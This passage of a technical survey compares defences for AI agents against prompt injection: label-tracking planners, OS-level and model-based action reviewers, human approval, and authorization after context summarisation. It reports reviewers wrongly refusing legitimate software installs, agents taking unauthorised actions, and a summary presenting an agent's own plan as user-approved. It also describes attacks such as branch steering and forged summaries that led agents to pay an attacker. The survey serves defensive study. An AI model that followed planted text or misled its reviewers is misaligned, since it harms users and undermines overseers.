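A request to summarise the three emails and send the summary to a particular colleague is easier to handle. The planner can choose which tools to call from the request alone, so it never has to look inside a variable and its context stays trusted. The summary's secrecy label allows only people who sent or received all three emails to read it, and that may be nobody except the user. The summary can still be sent because the email policy requires either a trusted decision or permitted readers, not both.

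### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, another system from 2025, uses the same pattern. Two of its developers also worked on AgentDojo. Its planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs, which is why *Environment Steering* (2026) classes it as a planning-time defence. An interpreter then runs the program, labels every value and checks the policies at each tool call. The program can include conditions, such as booking a hotel if its rating is above four, but only for situations the planner foresaw.

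FIDES's planner chooses one tool call at a time and sees each result unless it would make the planner's context less trusted. If a tool returns emails with trusted dates and untrusted bodies, the planner sees the dates and gets variables for the bodies. It can also open a variable and read the contents, but its context is untrusted from then on. FIDES can therefore change its plan after reading a document, whereas CaMeL's planner never reads the document. However, FIDES's policies will block many of the actions it might then choose.

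Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES prevents data from flowing directly to people who aren't allowed to read it, but the proof does not cover what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions. They consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would rule out nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in its tracking. CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labelled "public" even though it reveals a secret. The interpreter also restarts failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels, so a series of failures can leak information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, acknowledges that its version inherits the first gap. Both gaps are flaws in CaMeL's implementation, and Garby and colleagues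 avoid them in their own language, with computer-checked proofs.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its actions as code in Scala. Before the code runs, the compiler rejects it if it could pass secret data to an unauthorised destination. In 131 trials, which combined ordinary tasks with planted text or asked for secrets directly, no secrets leaked with the check on. Without it, secrets leaked in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 11 with MiniMax M2.5. With the check on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed 99.2% of the user tasks and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0%, partly because the agents could pass secret documents to a separate, trusted model for summarising. The guarantee covers only the Scala code, not what an outside program does once the agent has started it.

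### Results on AgentDojo

After Costa and colleagues checked the successful AgentDojo attacks by hand and removed those they thought the benchmark had misjudged, 152 remained against an unprotected agent built on GPT-4o. Against FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded with its policies switched off and none with them on. No attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with labels and policies but no variables, either. The policies provide the security, and the variables are meant to recover some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise block.

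The way Costa and colleagues labeled the data also contributed to the zeros. AgentDojo's data comes without labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator labeling real data doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear, and an untrusted field mislabeled as trusted would pass the checks.

The next table shows the share of tasks that agents built on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, completed when no attack was present. The second column shows how many tasks require the agent to read data before it can determine what to do.

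| Suite | Steps depend on data | No protection | Labels and policies only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 43% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the suites | | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed an average of only 50.0% of tasks, against 84.3% without protection. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the isolated model. The improvement with o1 suggests that some of this loss comes from the model's difficulty with an unfamiliar way of working. That part should shrink as models improve, but the part caused by the policies will remain.

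AgentDojo counted some tasks as completed when the agent had succeeded by luck. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, so the agent didn't read any of them. It decided that a large amount was suspicious enough and changed the password.

For CaMeL, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) quotes a much smaller loss, with 77% of AgentDojo's tasks completed against 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues got a very different result when they reran CaMeL on the banking suite:

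| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

They also cite a test in which CaMeL with its policies on completed 7 of the 21 Slack tasks. The banking and Slack results cannot come from the same configuration as the 77%, which is about 75 of the 97 tasks. If CaMeL completed only 6 of the 16 banking tasks and 7 of the 21 Slack tasks, it would have had to complete about 62 of the remaining 60 to reach that total. The models, policies or versions may have differed. The rerun is the better guide to how many tasks are lost to the policies, since everything else stayed the same, but it is small. With 16 tasks run three times each, the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends almost 27 percentage points either way.

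In the rerun, the policies also added little protection against these particular attacks. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attacker needs a tool or a file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so writing the plan before reading any data should be enough to stop the attack. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with CaMeL's policies off, and in none of the 588 that finished with them on. On this evidence, the policies cut CaMeL's completed tasks by almost half and stopped fewer than 1% of attacks. But AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL, and an adaptive attacker would concentrate on the other third of the pairs, where the user's plan already contains what the attacker needs.

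### When the steps are in the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. Forwarding three emails to Slack is data-independent, and so is summarising them first, as long as the isolated model writes the summary. In a data-dependent task, the agent has to read some of the data before it can choose its next action.

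The clearest example of a blocked task is a user asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email. The planner can't plan the actions in advance because they are in the email's body. The isolated model can read them but has no tools, and a yes-or-no answer can't convey ten different errands to the planner. FIDES's planner can open the email, but the trusted-action policy then refuses every consequential call the list requires.

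Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have this form, such as reading a file and making the payment or changing the address that it specifies. Costa and colleagues examined FIDES's failures with GPT-4o and found that most were refusals the system was designed to make. On the banking suite, the agent with labels and no variables completed 37.5% of tasks with both GPT-4o and o1, and CaMeL completed 37.5% with two much newer models. Since models of such different ability all completed the equivalent of 6 tasks in 16, the rules are probably setting the limit.

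A better check on the labels would not help, because a genuine to-do list and an attacker's carry the same label. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can override the label. Before it has read anything, it may declare in its plan that it will treat the contents of a certain file as trusted. Without this option, its completion rate in banking fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. With the option, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, the attacker had replaced the file, and the agent did exactly what the user had asked. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their own tests and placed it outside the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop.

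More precise labels would allow some of the blocked tasks. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so an operator could label a manager's emails as trusted and let the agent act on them. An attacker could then reach the agent by taking over the manager's account or through anything the manager pastes into a message. Other tasks would stay blocked however the data was labelled. TypeGuard, a similar system, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and they suggest asking the user in those cases.

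### Labels that spread, and endorsement

Combining labels can only make them stricter. If an agent reads a web page in the morning, its context is still untrusted when the user asks for a payment in the afternoon. Secrecy labels also tighten, since each new source can remove permitted readers but never add any. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this label creep and warns that it can make agents unusable unless somebody devises safe rules for relaxing labels.

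Variables slow the spread of untrusted data, but a planner can lose this benefit by fetching data it doesn't need. In one Slack task, FIDES's planner made its context untrusted by fetching the list of channels, even though the user had already named the channel. Costa and colleagues mention another approach, in which software identifies the messages that influenced a model's answer and has the model answer again using only those. The second answer can carry a less restrictive label, but the model has to do some of its work twice.

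A person can also relax a label. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse a piece of data, or vouch that it is safe to act on. Their example is a harmless email listing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email, the data becomes trusted and the agent makes the ten calls without asking again.

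Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Prudentia also gives the planner information about the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner must write down why it needs to and which calls will follow. If more than one of the listed calls is consequential, it asks for endorsement. If only one is, it opens the variable and leaves that call for the user to approve. In one recorded run, the user wanted a link from an email and a summary of her appointments. The planner listed no consequential calls after reading them, so it opened both without asking her anything.

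Endorsing an email is faster than approving each action in it separately, but the user vouches for every line. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to a list of ten, the agent will carry it out with the others. With separate approvals, the eleventh would appear as its own request. How often people would miss such an item when endorsing an email is unknown. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out an equivalent of endorsement for secrecy. They prefer approval of each message, because whether the agent may share something private depends on the recipient and the circumstances.

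### Prudentia's results

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacks. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call, while the other three need it only for calls that fail a policy. Each cell shows the HITL load (approvals in completed tasks), then TCR@0 (the share of all tasks completed without any approvals), both averaged over five runs.

| Model | Basic agent | Labels and policies only | FIDES | Prudentia |
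|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4; 28.0% | 39.4; 38.4% | 7.8; 50.3% | 23.8; 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2; 24.3% | 32.4; 35.5% | 18.8; 50.1% | 16.4; 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6; 32.8% | 34.6; 42.5% | 36.8; 53.2% | 19.2; 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0; 35.1% | 40.4; 43.4% | 41.3; 57.1% | 7.3; 72.7% |

With o3-mini, labels alone cut approvals by a third, and FIDES cut them by more than half. Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES, but its rate of completing tasks unaided was nine percentage points higher.

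The main text generalises from o3-mini and o4-mini in ways that the appendix does not always support. It reports that labels and FIDES reduce approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 with no loss of completed tasks. This is true of o3-mini, but the factors are 1.4 and 1.3 with o4-mini, and both are about 1.3 with GPT-5. With GPT-4o, FIDES cut approvals far more, but it completed only 56.3% of the tasks even with unlimited approvals, against 72.2% for the basic agent. The main text also reports gains in unaided completion of 9.7% from labels and 10.7% from FIDES. Those are o4-mini's gains, in percentage points, and o3-mini's are 11.2 and 14.6.

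Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks unaided. With GPT-5, it needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed 72.7% of the tasks unaided, slightly more than the basic agent managed with unlimited approvals (72.3%). All four models tested are old by late-2026 standards. If the trend from GPT-4o to GPT-5 has continued, a current model would do better, because deciding when to open a variable is a planning problem and newer models plan better.

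The extra planning costs money. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 US cents with labels alone, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs. For most users, a few cents would be a small price for fewer interruptions.

Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Everything that a site's members had written was labelled untrusted, and the site's own buttons and menus were labelled trusted. Clicking, typing and opening a page all required a trusted decision. The attack figures are WASP's intermediate rates, which include attacks that the agent started but did not finish. The ranges cover GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini.

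| Site and agent | Attack success | Approvals per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, basic agent | 14.6% to 29.2% | 2.9 to 3.7 | 62.5% to 72.9% |
| GitLab, Prudentia | 0% | 0 | 72.9% to 85.4% |
| Reddit, basic agent | 36.1% to 61.1% | 1.0 to 1.7 | 25.0% to 47.2% |
| Reddit, Prudentia | 0% | 0 | 50.0% to 63.9% |

Prudentia appears to increase task completion on WASP, because the planted text often confused the basic agent but never reached Prudentia's planner. But WASP's easy user tasks are all data-independent, meaning an agent can do them without reading untrusted text, so FIDES should do about as well as Prudentia. A task such as replying to the questions in a post would test whether the agent can still work when it needs the untrusted text.

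### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a computer through its screen seems least suited to this kind of isolation, because it decides where to click by looking at the display, and anything on the display could come from an attacker. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to such agents with a method they call NOVA.

In the CaMeL version, the planner has no access to the screen, so it writes a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a browser that is already open or a click that fails. At each branching point, an isolated model that can read images describes the screen, another isolated call compares the description with those situations, and the program takes the matching branch. These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in the longer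 programs are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation. With CaMeL-NOVA, the agent completed 62 of them (56.9%) at least once in five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt. The higher figure assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt, and on a real computer the failed ones may leave changes behind.

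They also report an improvement of up to 19% for smaller models, which needs the same caution. This figure compares the best of three attempts by UI-TARS, a small open model, with its ordinary score. On the first attempt, the isolated version completed 51 of the 339 tasks that a program could grade, while the unprotected agent completed 60. The isolated version also had a separate planner, and the choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of model operating the screen.

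On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS could do without isolation, the FIDES version (Fides-NOVA) completed 33.3% on the first attempt and 66.7% within five attempts, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for the CaMeL version (CaMeL-NOVA). CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as the unprotected agent, and Fides-NOVA used 29.6 times as many. CaMeL's planner writes its program once, whereas FIDES's planner runs again at every step with the full history. Rerunning the planner adds few tokens on AgentDojo's short tasks, but it adds many in a session at a screen, which has many more steps.

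Neither version checks the two policies. A policy can treat a payment tool differently from a search tool, but a click at given coordinates could do anything, depending on what is on the screen. Isolation still prevents planted text from adding actions to the program, but an attacker who controls part of the screen can mislead the isolated model about what is there. The program may then take a branch that the planner wrote for another situation and, for example, open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried two extra checks, one that compares the screen with the page's underlying code and one that consults a second model. Attacks got past both, and the second check raised token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

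## Review of an action by a model or a person before it runs

Nobody can write a useful rule for a click at given coordinates, but the click's effects pass through the operating system, which has to start a program, open a file or connect to another machine. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pauses each sensitive operation at the operating-system level, assesses whether the operation fits the user's task, and then resumes the program or ends it.

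### Pausing operations in the operating system

AgentSentinel places 16 probes in a Linux system. They record when the agent, or any program it has started, launches or kills another program, opens, deletes or renames a file, or uses the network. An operation that the settings class as sensitive goes through these steps:

1. AgentSentinel suspends the program that attempted the operation.
2. Fixed rules settle the clear cases.
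3. If no rule applies, AgentSentinel looks for the operation in a store of earlier approvals. Each approval covers one use, the current task or all tasks.
4. If there is no earlier approval, a language model receives a summary of the task, the paused operation, and the chain of programs and events that led to it. It returns a verdict and an explanation.
5. AgentSentinel resumes the program or ends it. If it ends the program, it adds a security alert to the error message the agent receives, and the agent can try another way.

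For instance, when an agent clicks a browser icon, the reviewing model receives the information that a browser has started and can compare that with a request to view a web page.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on 60 attacks, each attached to a different realistic task. The attacks include indirect prompt injection, attempts to shut down the agent's software, and ordinary programs with hidden malicious functions. With no defence, 87% of the attacks succeeded on average across four models. The next table shows the share of cases that each defence handled successfully, averaged over the same models.

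| Defence | Successful defence |
|---|---|
| AgentSentinel | 79.6% |
| Reviewing model without the system trace | 29.2% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's general safety classifier | 28.8% |
| Rewriting the request to stress the user's goal | 21.3% |
| Prompt Guard, Meta's detector of malicious prompts | 15.0% |
| Markers around the user's request | 9.6% |

The second row is AgentSentinel without its tracing, so the reviewing model received only the conversation and the tool calls. Both versions used the same models, so the gap of 50 percentage points comes from the full system's extra information and the additional places where it could intervene.

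The average hides a large difference between models. Each model served as both agent and reviewer:

| Model | Successful defence | Wrong refusal | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 61.7% | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| Average | 79.6% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

In the remaining cases, the task or the attack failed for other reasons. Hu and colleagues swap the definitions of the two error rates in one table, but their discussion of individual cases fits the headings used here.

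Most of the wrong refusals involved installing software. In one task, an agent built on GPT-4o had to extract text from a PDF. The reviewer refused to let it install a standard tool because installation changes the system. The agent then tried to build the tool from its source code, the reviewer refused again, and the agent gave up.

The 10.8% comes from cases that all contained an attack, and it excludes wrong refusals where the agent still finished the task, so it is not a false denial rate for ordinary work. Each model had 60 cases, so one case changes a model's rate by 1.7 percentage points.

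The delay from AgentSentinel's reviews is hard to judge because Hu and colleagues give no figure in seconds; network delays varied too much for reliable timing. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AgentSentinel paused 4,990 operations over the 60 tasks. Rules settled 56% of them, earlier approvals settled 14%, and the reviewing model decided the other 30%, which took about 25 model queries per task, or 2.8 per tool call.

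AgentSentinel lets reviews hold up a program for at most 110 seconds in total, about 90% of how long the agent waits for a tool. After that, it stops pausing the program and only logs what it does. This keeps slow reviews from making tools fail, but it no longer meets Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. Ending the program at the limit would be safer but would leave more tasks unfinished.

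Hu and colleagues also tried five adaptive attacks against each of the four models. AgentSentinel stopped 17 of the 20. In all three that succeeded, a GPT model was summarising the task or reviewing the operation.

### Learned patterns first, then a model

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) is designed to decide on most tool calls without using a model. It records where each argument of a call came from: the user's request, a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or an untrusted one such as an email. Three layers then use this record.

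The first layer compares the call with earlier runs, some legitimate and some under attack. It checks which calls came before and where the arguments came from, then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear. Sequeira and colleagues built two versions of this layer, a classifier that learns from the earlier runs and a set of rules that combine 11 hand-written tests. The second layer allows an unclear call if its sensitive values, such as recipients, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. Any call still unresolved goes to a language model, which receives the user's request, the call, the sources of its arguments and short excerpts from any untrusted text involved.

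Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number that is untrusted and new to the system. Neither of the first two layers can then decide whether to allow the payment, but the model can allow it because the user asked for it. The model could allow payment of an attacker's invoice that looks just like a real one for the same reason, and Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the system won't reliably stop this.

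They report that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of legitimate runs on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Both figures come from rules fitted to the same runs that they were then tested on. Results on runs that played no part in the fitting are a better guide:

| First layer | Runs used for fitting | Injections blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
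| Rules | The test runs themselves | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules | Other runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Classifier | Other runs from the same benchmarks, plus 10% of a separate dataset | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Rules | A separate dataset | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Classifier | A separate dataset | 90.9% | 64.4% |

Protection hardly changes from row to row, but the share of legitimate runs that the system wrongly blocks rises from about 5% to between 13% and 36%. Agent-Sentry examined recordings in these tests, so an agent could not recover from a refusal. In live use, some of the blocked runs might still have succeeded.

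Part of the problem is a shortage of data, since the two benchmarks supplied only 126 legitimate runs for seven agents. On the developers' own dataset of 5,380 runs, the classifier version blocked 96.8% of injections and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, and only 3.1% of decisions went to the model. But a language model wrote the requests in that dataset, and most of them state at least one sensitive value, such as the account to pay. AgentDojo's requests often require the agent to get the account from a file. Sequeira and colleagues consider the requests in their own dataset more realistic. The more often people ask an agent to pay whatever a file specifies, the closer the system's false denials will be to those in the table.

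The same dataset shows why a fixed list of recipients is not enough. One address belongs to a genuine recipient in some tasks and is the attacker's target in others, so the list will be wrong for some tasks whether or not it includes that address. With rules written once for each agent, Progent blocked 97.7% of the injections but allowed only 69.2% of the legitimate runs.

The reviewing model did almost as well without the other layers, blocking 95.4% of injections and allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs. The first two layers mainly save time. Each model query took 1.2 seconds, so reviewing every action this way adds 2.4 seconds to an average run, while the full system adds 0.07 seconds. The first two layers also make the result depend less on the model's prompt. When Sequeira and colleagues replaced its tuned instructions with plain ones, the same model blocked only 75.5% of injections and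 allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs.

### What the reviewing model reads

A model that reviews actions can be misled, and some of what it reads comes from the agent it is checking. Li and colleagues found this in tests of coding agents, where a model-based permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. An agent that has followed planted instructions may then describe a harmful action as something the user wanted.

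Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the tool results, because they may contain planted text. Without these, the reviewer sometimes lacks the information to judge an action. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. Anthropic also tested the reviewer with different inputs on a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The reviewer missed more of these actions when it also received the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

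According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer for Codex also receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. The extra information should help the reviewer recognise legitimate actions, but it also exposes it to planted text.

Agent-Sentry depends on the agent in another way, because the agent's own model reports where each argument came from. Software checks some of these reports against the source texts, which Sequeira and colleagues say reduces the dependence but does not remove it.

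A reviewing model can also be inconsistent. Jing found that five answers to the same case often disagreed, even at the least random setting, so an agent that tries again after a refusal may get approval. If a reviewer wrongly approved a harmful action 10% of the time, and each verdict were independent, at least one of three attempts would be approved 27% of the time. Both products therefore limit retries. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex stops after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

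In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer. They are fixing these weaknesses but do not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

### Approval by people

The older method is to ask the user. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* was published in March 2026, Claude Code by default needed approval for every file write and shell command. Codex asks less often because it runs in a sandbox. It needs approval to write outside the permitted folders, make a network connection that the sandbox blocks, visit a new website in its browser or use certain external tools. Users can approve one action or, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, every action of that type for the rest of the session. Approving a whole type saves time but, unlike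 an approval tied to exact content, it covers actions the user hasn't seen.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers refused only six of those it missed.

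Developers working on their own projects may be more careful than the testers, who had none of their own code or data at risk. The people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who did not, and the figures come from the company that sells the reviewer. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is far below what studies assume when they treat every human approval as correct.

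Users also remove the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any use of an interpreter such as Python, which is much the same because an interpreter can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

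The products have encouraged this by offering few options between unrestricted access and constant requests for approval. Rashidi cites a review of 290 misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose one or the other for file access.

### Fewer prompts in coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both reduce the number of prompts in two stages. Routine actions run without review inside a boundary, and a model reviews most of what crosses it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex agents at OpenAI:

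| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Crossed the boundary with the reviewer's approval | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. The sandbox accounts for most of the actions that need no human decision, and its setup determines how many it covers. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to extend the sandbox to the folders they regularly use and to avoid broad rules, such as allowing anything that starts with "python".

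In Claude Code's auto mode, tools that only read files run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows it. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as those that allow interpreters. The reviewer has more than twenty written grounds for blocking an action, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, and a few exceptions. One exception allows installing software that the project's files already list, which is similar to the actions that AgentSentinel's GPT reviewers kept refusing.

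Each review starts with a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. Only if this check objects does the model reason about the action at length. Both companies have published error rates for their reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals | Missed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast check only | 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls | 6.6% of 52 real unauthorised actions; 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
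| Claude Code, both checks | 0.4% of the same calls | 17% of the same actions; 5.7% of the same leaks |
| Codex | 0.9% of real actions that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic unauthorised actions; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

The longer check removes nearly all of Claude Code's wrong refusals, but it also lets through more than twice as many unauthorised actions. The 17% it misses is about nine of only 52 such actions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change is not consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic regards the reviewer as a clear improvement for people who would otherwise switch off the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every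 permission prompt carefully.

If each review had a 0.4% chance of wrongly refusing an action, about a third of sessions with 100 independent reviews would contain at least one wrong refusal. Most wrong refusals only lead to a retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, but Anthropic does not report how many of those refusals were correct.

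OpenAI judged whether refusals were wrong by users' own approvals. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that users approve commands they don't understand, so some of the 0.9% may have been correct refusals. The reviewer missed 0.7% of injections across three kinds of attack, but 9.8% across all the kinds OpenAI tested, including data deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The two companies used different test cases, so the table doesn't show whose product is better.

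One test did put both products through the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to run 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each:

| Models | Attack success with no reviewer | Attack success with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Codex reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The Claude models resisted nearly all attacks on their own, leaving very few for Anthropic's reviewer to stop, so its score of zero mostly reflects the models' resistance. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs and did not include the protections in each company's own browser products.

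Apollo Research, a British safety company, ran a harder test of Anthropic's reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project, such as whether its code was public.

Data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users choose their own mode, and people who choose differently may also give their agents different work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes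 to live systems themselves.

### Permissions after the context is summarised

A reviewer that bases its decisions on the user's messages needs those messages to actually come from the user. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary written by a model. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 of these automatic replacements in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the summary as a message from the user, although it could contain text from emails, documents and attackers.

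Fei and colleagues tested Progent, which writes rules from the user's request, normally once per session. In sessions with two tasks, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases with one set of rules, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote new rules for each request. The researchers therefore used the second method, so Progent wrote some rules after a summary had replaced the conversation.

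In the main example, the user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which an attacker wrote, mentions a different account without giving any instruction. The harness then summarises the conversation, and the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When Progent's rules were written from the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with GPT-4o as the writer and 59% with GPT-5.5. Rules written from the user's own words never allowed it. In a further test, an agent operating under rules written from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

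In another experiment, Fei and colleagues traced the cause to the summary's position. When they put the summary in the user's position, the rules gained new permissions in 21 of 30 cases and named the attacker's account in 16. The rules did not change in any of 28 cases when they supplied the same summary as a tool result.

The summarising models were not careless. When the planted text was an instruction, recent models flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely flagged an account number written as ordinary data, because a genuine notice would look the same. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system that decides from text alone. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that the system allows an action based on a genuine record, and *p*ₐ the probability that it allows the same action based on a forged one. Then:

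*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the total variation distance between the distributions of texts the system receives in the two cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If *d* is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. A better model can get closer to this limit but can't pass it without information about who wrote what.

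Their remedy supplies that knowledge. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the message unchanged. Progent then works from these messages alone, while the agent reads the summary. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the rules allow nothing. Fei and colleagues tested this on 40 AgentDojo runs under attack:

| Source of the rules | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
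|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Tagged user messages | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Tagged user messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Tagged user messages | The user's messages, no summary | 1 | 26 |
| The user's request | Full conversation, never summarised | 2 | 27 |

The fix improved both security and utility. The summary causes most of the remaining drop in completed tasks, since an agent that read only the user's messages did nearly as well as one with the full conversation. The one attack that succeeded in that condition had also succeeded without summarising. These runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might make better use of a summary.

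The problem can arise without an attacker. One Codex user reported that a summary had presented the agent's own plan as something the user had authorised. The summaries can also vary from run to run. Even at the least random setting, the summarising model made the same choice about whether to keep the attacker's account or address in 55 of 60 repeated cases.

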